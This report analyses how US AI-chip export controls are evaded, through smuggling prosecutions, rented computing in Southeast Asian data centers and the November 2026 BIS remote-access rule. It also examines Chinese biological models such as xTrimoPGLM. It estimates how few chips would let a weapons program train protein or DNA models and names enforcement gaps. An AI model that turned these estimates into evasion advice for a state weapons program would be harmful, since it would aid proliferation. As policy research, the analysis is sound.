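Smuggling appears to have peaked, at least for a while, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) cites a Financial Times finding that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally over the next three months. Epoch AI is unsure whether the growth has continued, because prosecutors have broken up several large operations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion more likely. Shipments to American-owned companies in those countries can qualify for an exemption, according to Mint.

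### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. That sum is the value of all those purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a value only for those sent in a few weeks of spring 2025, at least $510 million.

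One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant was still a fugitive that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two. Super Micro is not a defendant, and the company says in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

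According to the prosecutor, the first conviction for smuggling AI chips came from a smaller case in Texas. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes the plea of Alan Hao Hsu, who dealt in H100s and H200s. The $160 million includes chips he only tried to buy or export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth got through, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, puts the number that got through at 1,776 H100s.

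Other cases are smaller still. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one group delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, before agents stopped its next two shipments. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

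Such penalties may not deter many people. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, when BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Prosecutors have disclosed little about who used the chips. In the Hsu case, they did not speculate about the users, although the US attorney pointed out that such chips can help design weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Super Micro servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, a Russian trade report, reports that four universities linked to China's military obtained restricted Super Micro servers. An FBI official said that Greg Lui, a California businessman arrested in October 2026, had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to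 the Chinese government. The charges against him, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), remain unproven.

None of these accounts connects the chips to biological or chemical work. This is only weak evidence that no such work is happening, because a secret program would hide its purchases, and a military university that received a server could use it for almost anything.

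### How far one order would go

The Lui case includes a price that makes it possible to turn dollars into chips. Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. If each was a standard server with eight chips:

$7.6 million ÷ 27 ≈ $281,000 per server

$281,000 ÷ 8 ≈ $35,000 per chip

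At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 H100s. The true number is uncertain because some of the alleged shipments contained A100s, which are older and slower.

Training the protein model ESMC 6B in three months would take about 77 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Evo 2 would take about 730, and Grok 4 roughly 160,000. The next table shows how long all the chips in each case, working together, would take to do the arithmetic in each model's final training run.

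| Case | Legal status in October 2026 | Approximate chips | ESMC 6B | Evo 2 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order in the Lui case | Charged | 216 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 185 years |
| 400 A100s | Charged | 126 H100-equivalents | 8 weeks | 17 months | 320 years |
| Hsu | Guilty plea | 1,776 H100s | 4 days | 5 weeks | 23 years |
| Lui, all alleged shipments | Charged | 8,500 H100s | 20 hours | 8 days | 5 years |
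| Super Micro, all $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, two defendants contesting or at large | 141,000 H100-equivalents | 1 hour | 11 hours | 3.5 months |

Epoch AI's Super Micro estimate assumes that every server reached China. The shortest times in that row are theoretical, since nobody would spread a protein model over so many chips.

The case involving 400 A100s is probably the most informative for biological weapons. It amounts to about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025, but those chips could match the training compute of one of the largest open protein models in two months and that of AlphaFold 2 in less than a day. A developer would need more chips for experiments and failed attempts, but even several times as many would be a small order.

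This also means the disagreement over the total hardly matters for a biological program. Even the bottom of the CNAS range for 2024, 13,000 H100-equivalents, is about 18 times what a developer would need to train Evo 2 in three months. To keep 77 chips from a determined government, enforcement would have to intercept nearly all smuggled chips before delivery. Epoch AI points out that investigators often learn of earlier shipments only after they catch a repeat offender, by which time the chips are gone.

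The number of smuggled chips matters a great deal for training a frontier model. To train a model like Grok 4 in three months, a developer would need more than half of the chips if smugglers delivered 290,000 H100-equivalents, but only a tenth if they delivered 1.6 million.

### The drawbacks of smuggled chips

Supporters of the controls can reply that a smuggled chip is worth less than one bought legally, because it costs more, comes without the manufacturer's help, and is hard to combine with thousands of others in one cluster. After Lui's arrest, an Nvidia spokesperson similarly called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically" (Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*). Nvidia has an interest in playing down the trade, but these disadvantages are real.

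CNAS cites a smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about $15,000 more than the price in the Lui case. The two prices come from different deals, though Epoch AI also thinks smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A $15,000 premium would add about $1.2 million to the cost of 77 chips, $11 million to the cost of 730, and $2.4 billion to the cost of 160,000. The first two sums would be negligible for a government, but the third might deter a company that answers to investors.

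The lack of support also matters much more for a large cluster. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. A cluster of 77 chips with the same failure rate per chip would stop about once a month. Its operators could keep a few spare chips and restart from the last saved copy of the model without Nvidia's help.

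Gathering the chips is perhaps the hardest part for a frontier developer, which needs compatible hardware, fast connections and a great deal of electricity at one site or a few closely linked sites. One gray-market seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time. One such order could meet all of a protein laboratory's needs, but a frontier developer would need more than 500 to assemble 160,000 H100s, and it would be conspicuous.

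The largest physics simulations also need big, tightly connected clusters, so the supporters' reply is partly right for nuclear weapons design. Screening molecules and running a downloaded model don't need such clusters, because each calculation is separate. A laboratory can spread the work over mismatched machines in several buildings, and a broken chip delays only its share.

### Chips that need no smuggling

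In China, an institute may not need smugglers. BIS's rules exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Nvidia designed a gaming card, the RTX 4090 D, to fall just under that limit and began selling it in China around the end of 2023. Its rated speed is about 30% of an H100's, but it has much less memory and exchanges data with other cards slowly, so it is better suited to small models than to Evo 2. The faster RTX 5090 is over the limit, but sellers advertise it openly on Chinese social media, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

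Some older data-center chips, such as the V100, are also slow enough that the chip rules don't cover them. Eight V100s were enough to train RoseTTAFold. Selling such chips to a known weapons institute would still require a license under the end-user and end-use rules, but someone selling used V100s in Shenzhen is unlikely to apply for one.

China also has a large stock of fast chips that it bought legally. For about a year after the first rule in 2022, Nvidia could legally sell Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the A100 and H100 but did arithmetic as fast. The technology analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that period, which include other products, exceeded $9 billion. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025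 restriction, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That is 300 times the computing power needed to train Evo 2 in three months.

Huawei and other Chinese companies make more AI chips than any biological institute would need. Epoch AI notes that the supply is divided among many developers, which makes large training runs harder. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China had used Chinese chips for training. But a government laboratory that needs only a few dozen servers wouldn't have to compete with large developers such as Alibaba for a year's output.

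### Russia

US export controls on Russia cover far more than AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has required licenses for a widening range of electronics, including ordinary processors and graphics cards, and it refuses most applications. A Russian laboratory therefore cannot legally buy the gaming cards and V100s that a Chinese laboratory can buy freely. Russia has no good domestic substitute either. Its companies designed processors but relied on Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

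But Russia had bought chips before the sanctions. In November 2021 the internet company Yandex had a machine with 1,592 A100s in the world supercomputer rankings. Those chips could match ESMC 6B's training compute in two weeks and Evo 2's in just over four months.

Russia has apparently bought many more since. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, based on trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year. The servers were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 each, which is close to the price of the H100 servers in the Lui case. That server model holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000. That many chips would be enough to train any published biological model but far too few for a competitive frontier model. Trade records don't identify who used the servers, so they provide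 no information about Russia's weapons laboratories.

### Iran and North Korea

American restrictions on Iran and North Korea are older and broader. The embargo on Iran covers nearly all American goods, with exceptions such as personal phones and laptops. Almost all American exports to North Korea, except food and medicine, need a license. Since 2017, the United Nations Security Council has also banned all countries from selling North Korea machinery and electrical equipment, a category that includes computers. Gaming cards, older data-center chips and Chinese AI chips all fall under that ban. Outsiders have known less about how well the ban works since 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations.

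Known cases show that Iran and North Korea can obtain foreign technology, but they provide little evidence about AI chips. In November 2026 a jury in New York convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, some of which concerned business in countries under US sanctions, including Iran and North Korea. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. The case concerned the telecommunications company's conduct over many years, not AI chips. ServerNews notes that Super Micro also got into trouble over illegal shipments to Iran, well before the present case.

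North Korean officials paid a man in California about $2 million to ship them firearms, ammunition and other military items, according to MCAC's *Chinese National Sentenced for Acting at North Korea’s Direction to Export Firearms*. That money could have bought 40 H100s at the smugglers' price of $50,000 each. Those chips could match AlphaFold 2's training compute in just over two days and ESMC 6B's in about six months.

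So a lack of money wouldn't prevent a small program. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange in February 2025. That is hundreds of times the cost of 77 smuggled chips, but less than a fifth of the $8 billion that 160,000 chips would cost. The larger cluster would also need at least 200 megawatts of electricity, a heavy burden on a country with chronic power shortages, whereas the ten servers needed for 77 chips draw about as much as a small office building.

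The controls probably constrain these two countries more than China or Russia. In 2021, Iran announced a new national supercomputer with a speed of just over half a petaflop, roughly what one server with eight H100s can reach in 64-bit matrix arithmetic. In a country with so little computing, losing one shipment could set a project back by months, while a Chinese institute could order again. Scientists would also have fewer machines to learn on, and a government with few experienced engineers may find it harder to run a cluster than to buy one.

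Iran and North Korea don't depend only on direct shipments from American suppliers. Sellers on China's gray market have offered hundreds of H100s at a time, and Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China isn't illegal. An Iranian or North Korean buyer would need only a tiny share of that stock. Stopping such a sale would depend mostly on Chinese customs officers and police, over whom BIS has no authority.

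## Renting controlled chips through foreign data centers

A weapons institute can use a controlled chip without owning it. Until late 2026, a Chinese organization that couldn't legally import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. BIS now restricts such rentals, but only when they exceed an amount of computing that few biological models need.

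### How renting escaped the rules

Export controls were written for things that move, but a rented chip stays in place and only data travels between it and the customer. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the new rule, describes this advice as widely cited.

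In October 2023 BIS began requiring licenses to send controlled chips almost anywhere if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This clearly covered a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that wanted to buy servers, and in May 2026 BIS issued guidance on such overseas subsidiaries. But the subsidiary could apparently still rent the same servers from an unrelated Malaysian company. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. BIS asked the public what to do about renting when it issued the rule.

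Companies built data centers to meet the demand. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly ranked among the top importers of America's most advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. INF Tech said it did no military research.

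BIS seemed to think it needed a new law to stop such rentals. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote use of a chip much as it controls shipments. The House passed the bill with bipartisan support in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule that November. The bill will lapse when Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

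### Megaspeed

The best-known investigation into this trade concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. It has reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). That would buy about 137,000 H100s at $35,000 each, the price in the Lui smuggling case.

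Megaspeed is suspected of moving chips into China, which would clearly have broken the export rules, and, separately, of giving Chinese companies remote access to chips in Southeast Asia. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy* summarizes Bloomberg's allegation that Megaspeed rented computing capacity to Alibaba, and the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* places the suspected data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Such a rental, if it happened, may have been legal at the time.

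Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal chip transfers (NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*). Nvidia has also said that the claims of diversion to China were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after BIS's investigators asked for its sales records.

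In November 2026 the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Evertiq quotes the government's statement as referring to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US authorities and hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips.

Singapore's police and customs are separately investigating suspected false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offense, but they warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company.

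The inventory could help to settle whether Megaspeed's chips are where they should be, but not who had used them or for what.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Unusually, the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. Ekonomist reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed the Commerce Department for poor oversight of Nvidia's exports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*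 (2026)).

Since November 19, an exporter has needed a license to send controlled chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the data center does or will provide such access. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve rentals above that threshold.

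The threshold applies to all of a data center's customers from these countries together. Ten Chinese companies that each rented a hundred H100s from the same data center would exceed it. BIS also combines "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital.

The license requirement still applies after the chips are sold. A data center that bought chips for Malaysian customers would need a license before switching enough of them to Chinese customers, even if another company had imported the chips. WilmerHale notes that data centers American companies operate abroad are not exempt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect access. If a Singapore company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing counts as Chinese.

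Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from these countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it's reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything over 12 million TPP.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers software that does nothing except rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, so a model that designs proteins would not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

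BIS now requires licenses to export chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. American-owned buyers are exempt only if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement, with an exception for preapproved buyers. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

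BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, so it could still change the rule. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centers as key issues for companies to raise.

### Whether BIS can regulate renting

BIS's legal authority is strongest when a chip is about to be exported. Its rules have long held exporters responsible for what they know about a buyer's plans, and the new license works the same way. That authority is less certain when a foreign data center already has the chips and takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in its existing rules that covers a change in an item's use.

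WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It notes that Congress described the Remote Access Security Act as expanding BIS's powers, and that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the added powers. WilmerHale also finds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

Even more contentiously, BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to Chinese companies themselves. By this account, the control already applied if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the control under this interpretation to report themselves.

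Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS's 2009 advice, its 2023 request for comments and its support for new legislation suggest that it once read its powers more narrowly. In BIS's defense, "for an entity" is broad language, and a data center built entirely for one Chinese customer isn't very different from one the customer bought. That argument is weaker for a data center that rents 51% of its chips to a Chinese company and the rest to hospitals.

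A company might struggle to get a court to hear a case on the question, because the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts many of the agency's decisions from the usual judicial review. Most data centers will probably follow the rule anyway, because they need BIS's permission, or at least its tolerance, to buy their next chips.

### What 12 million TPP can train

The National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832:

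12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data center can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, they can do:

757 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6e22 FLOP a day

The next table shows how long one customer renting all the chips would take to match the final training runs of several models.

| Model | Kind | Training FLOP | Time on 757 H100s |
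|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | about 3e21 | 3 hours |
| A model at the 2023 reporting threshold for biology | Biological | 1e23 | 4 days |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25e24 | 12 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.28e24 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | General | 5.8e24 | 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 3.64e25 | 4 years |
| Grok 4 | General | about 5e26 | 53 years |

The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a model like Grok 4 on rented chips without a license, but it allows enough compute to train any biological model with a published compute estimate. The permitted chips could also provide enough compute within a year to train some strong Chinese general models, although a company that spent seven months on one training run would have no rented chips left for experiments during that time.

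These times don't depend much on which chip the customer rents. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips, which together do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 757 H100s. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, might finish in little more than half the time, because chips process them about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

INF Tech's reported arrangement in Indonesia would be well over the limit:

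2,300 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million TPP

That is about seven times the threshold. An arrangement of this size would now need a license unless it qualified for the recommender exemption.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy more than twice as much computing power without a license. It is low for a business that trains general models, but BIS would have to limit Chinese customers to two H100s, a quarter of a standard server, to make training a model like ESMC 6B take nearly ten years. For training Evo 2 to take as long, the limit would have to be about 18. Either limit would require BIS to license thousands of small rentals to drug companies, students and software developers, and a Chinese institute could still use chips inside China.

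BIS says it is concerned about computing power for training or running advanced models, including the general models that supporters consider most useful to a weapons program. It didn't design the threshold to stop biological models.

### Rules that apply below the threshold

A rental below 12 million TPP can still fail BIS's 50% test, which has no minimum size and so can be stricter than the new threshold for a small data center. Suppose a company in Thailand wants to import 100 H100s and rent 77 of them to a Chinese laboratory, enough to train ESMC 6B in three months. The rental would use only a tenth of the permitted TPP, but the laboratory would be the main user, so by BIS's reading the exporter would need a license. A Chinese customer could rent 757 H100s without failing this test only if the data center had at least 1,514.

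Rules about weapons also apply to rentals of any size. BIS prohibits Americans from knowingly supporting chemical or biological weapons programs without a license, including by providing services. An American cloud company therefore couldn't legally rent even one chip to a customer it knew was designing such a weapon. But the prohibition applies only if the company knows, and a customer with a secret weapons program has a strong reason to hide it.

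BIS tried to make suspicious deals easier to spot in May 2025 by calling the training of AI models for companies from arms-embargoed countries a red flag. A foreign company risks being added to the Entity List if it trains a model for such companies that could support weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) notes that the guidance also addressed Americans who support such training. A red flag requires a supplier to ask more questions, but it doesn't prohibit a sale if the answers are satisfactory.

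For Iran and North Korea, sanctions matter more than the threshold. The Treasury's sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to either country, with some exceptions, so they covered renting chips even when the export rules did not. Without the sanctions, the threshold would allow them a lot of computing power, since 757 H100s are nearly a hundred times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic as the national supercomputer that Iran announced in 2021. A data center in Southeast Asia might not be subject to American sanctions in the same way, but it would risk losing its suppliers and banks if it served either government.

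The new rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. A chip in Virginia hasn't been exported, and the National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover computing rented from it, whatever the amount. The prohibition on supporting weapons programs still applies there, and American investigators can get records from a company in Virginia more easily than from one in Malaysia.

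### Military-linked customers

Chinese organizations that the United States considers a security risk have sought chips to rent for years. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100s. The listing restricted what suppliers could ship to iFlytek, but BIS's earlier advice was that renting out computing power did not count as shipping.

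The most detailed evidence comes from public procurement records. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents in 2024 and found at least 11 organizations that had sought restricted American chips or AI models through cloud services. Four named Amazon as the provider, though they dealt with it through Chinese intermediaries. Amazon said it complied with American law, and Reuters noted that the law did not prohibit this kind of access.

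One institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. Reuters couldn't determine which company would provide them. BIS added the university to the Entity List in May 2024, citing quantum research with military uses. Each A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, so the 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of roughly 20 million. A foreign data center would now need a license to fill the order.

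Shenzhen University spent far less, about $28,000, on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s. At Amazon's list price at the time, roughly $12 an hour for each H100, that would buy about 2,300 H100-hours, enough to match AlphaFold 2's training compute. The records didn't specify the project, and Reuters didn't link any of these purchases to biological or chemical weapons.

Under the new rule, a chip seller must obtain a foreign data center's checks on who owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centers to review their customers too.

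Checks on a customer's ownership and order size are better at detecting a large Chinese developer than a small weapons project, because they show little about what the computing is for. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The companies probably would not have had to report a model trained only on protein data.

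## Biological models built in China under the controls

Since October 2022, Chinese developers of biological models have worked under chip export controls that their American and European rivals don't face. If a shortage of chips holds back biological modeling, Chinese models should be smaller, less accurate or released later than Western ones. Comparing the two groups is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on this question, but a rough one, because they also differ in money, data and what they choose to publish.

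The Chinese developers of biological models are mostly drug-discovery companies, internet companies and universities, and similar organizations build similar models in the United States and Europe. Building such a model is not evidence of weapons work. This section covers these models because they indicate how much biological computing people in China can do.

### xTrimoPGLM

The best-documented case is xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model built by Tsinghua University in Beijing and the drug-discovery company BioMap. Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded BioMap in 2020 with the investor Wei Liu, according to KrASIA's *BioMap envisions AI as the future of life sciences*.

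Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *xTrimoPGLM*, describe a model with 100 billion parameters, which they trained on 1 trillion tokens between January 18 and June 30, 2023. They used 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips. Exporting an A100 to China had by then required a license for about three months. The rule of thumb gives the training compute:

6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6e23 FLOP

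That made it one of the largest biological models anywhere. ESM2-15B, Meta's largest protein model, had taken about a seventh as much compute by the same rule. It was modest by the standards of general models, and Epoch AI compares its scale to that of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

The training was also inefficient. At 40% of peak speed, 768 A100s would have finished in about ten weeks. The run took five and a half months, so the chips averaged only about 18% of their peak. Chen and colleagues mention numerous hardware failures. Training also collapsed when they added a second task, continuing a sequence, to the original one of filling in hidden amino acids. This happened even when the new task made up only 1% of the work, a problem they hadn't seen in models a tenth of the size. They solved it by phasing in the new task over a thousand steps. A team with more chips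 could have recovered from such setbacks more quickly, but this one still completed the run.

In the developers' own tests, the extra size brought small gains in some cases and larger ones in others. In a revised paper, also called *xTrimoPGLM*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested the model on proteins that became public after its training data ended. They measured perplexity, which is how unsure a model is about an amino acid it has to predict, so lower is better. On proteins that shared at most half their sequence with the training data, xTrimoPGLM scored 10.81 and ESM2-15B scored 10.98. On a set that allowed up to 90% overlap, the scores were 6.70 and 7.25. The model also beat earlier methods on 15 of 18 prediction tasks, although its performance on about 12% of tasks seemed to get worse as training continued.

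BioMap published the trained weights, and the final version of *xTrimoPGLM* (2025) appeared in *Nature Methods*. Few laboratories can easily use the full model. *Benchmarking protein language models for protein crystallization*, an outside comparison, tested only the versions with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters because those fit on the researchers' GPUs.

### Where the A100s could have come from

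The simplest explanation is that someone bought the chips before October 2022. The first rule restricted new exports but did not require Chinese owners to give up chips they already had. BioMap's servers contained the 40-gigabyte A100, the earlier of two versions that Nvidia introduced in 2020. That is consistent with an early purchase but doesn't prove one.

From May to July 2022, before the controls, a Tsinghua group trained a general language model called GLM-130B on 96 servers with eight 40-gigabyte A100s each. Several of the same researchers later worked on xTrimoPGLM and reused much of GLM-130B's method, so they may have trained it on the same machines, or at least on machines from the same supplier.

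The chips may not have been in China. The revised paper lists BioMap Research's address in California, and the 2022 rule didn't stop a company in California from using A100s there. BioMap could also have rented chips in a third country, which the rules of early 2023 apparently allowed.

Baidu is another possible source of the chips. 唐 (2026) writes in a Chinese business report, *AI制药冲刺IPO 百图生科秘密递表港交所？*, that BioMap relies on a very large Baidu computing cluster that combines different kinds of chips. The report describes BioMap's position in 2026, so Baidu may not have supplied the chips in 2023.

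None of these routes requires smuggling, and the newest rules might not have stopped the project. The 768 A100s have an aggregate TPP of about 3.8 million, less than a third of the threshold in the remote access rule.

### Models since 2023

Chinese developers have released many biological models since xTrimoPGLM. The table pairs some of them with the Western models closest in purpose, though the matches are loose.

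| Chinese model | Developer | Parameters | Closest Western model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | BioMap and Tsinghua | 100 billion | ESM2-15B (2022), 15 billion |
| LucaOne (2025) | Alibaba Cloud and universities | about 1.8 billion | Evo 1 (2024), 7 billion |
| DPLM-2.1 (2025) | ByteDance and academic partners | 0.7 billion | ESM3, open version (2024), 1.4 billion |
| Genos (2025) | BGI-Research and Zhejiang Lab | 10 billion | Evo 2 (2025), 40 billion |
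| Latest xTrimo (2026) | BioMap | 268 billion | ESM3, largest version (2024), 98 billion |
| Trion-1 (2026) | Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 4 billion | ESM3, open version (2024), 1.4 billion |

BioMap's later models are the hardest to judge. In GeneOnline's *BioMap CEO Wei Liu on AI Drug Discovery*, Liu, now the company's chief executive, said the third version of xTrimo had more than 210 billion parameters, and 唐 reports 268 billion for the latest. But KrASIA reports that a 2021 version of xTrimo already had over a trillion, so the company has probably counted parameters differently at different times. xTrimo is now a family of seven models for DNA, RNA, proteins, cells, small molecules and other data, so a total for the family would be a poor guide to the size of any one model.

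Training a single 268-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using every parameter for each token, would have taken BioMap 1.6e24 FLOP, about 70% of Evo 2's total. The real number could be far from this. Lottering (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, reports that BioMap trains "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

According to Lottering, BioMap trained with Nvidia's software at 8-bit precision, which the A100's circuits don't support for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia added that support with the H100 generation in 2022, so BioMap probably had newer chips than it used for xTrimoPGLM. It could have bought H800s or H20s legally, or rented chips abroad.

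Alibaba's biological models are much smaller than its general ones. *Generalized Biological Foundation Model with Unified Nucleic Acid and Protein Language* (He, Fang et al., 2025) describes LucaOne, which Alibaba Cloud built with several universities. Its training data included DNA, RNA and protein sequences from 169,861 species, according to a conference abstract titled *Luca*. Training a model of LucaOne's size on a trillion tokens takes about 1.1e22 FLOP, which one server with eight H100s could perform in under six weeks.

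BGI-Research, which is on the Entity List, launched the genomic model Genos with Zhejiang Lab in October 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese institutes launch powerful AI model to find disease-causing gene mutations* (2025) reports that Genos can analyze up to a million DNA letters at once, the same as Evo 2. Genos has a quarter of Evo 2's parameters, so it would have needed at most a quarter of the training compute unless it was trained on more data.

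Baidu and ByteDance have concentrated on structure prediction, where the competition is easier to follow because many teams set out to reproduce AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind described that program in May 2024 but kept the code private until November. Baidu released its version, HelixFold3, in August. The American company Chai Discovery released a comparable program in September, and MIT followed in November, at about the same time as ByteDance released Protenix. Baidu and ByteDance both reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. ByteDance also lets anyone use Protenix commercially, while Google DeepMind prohibits commercial use of AlphaFold 3's weights. ByteDance's binder-design program did best on most targets in Liu and colleagues' largely in-house comparison.

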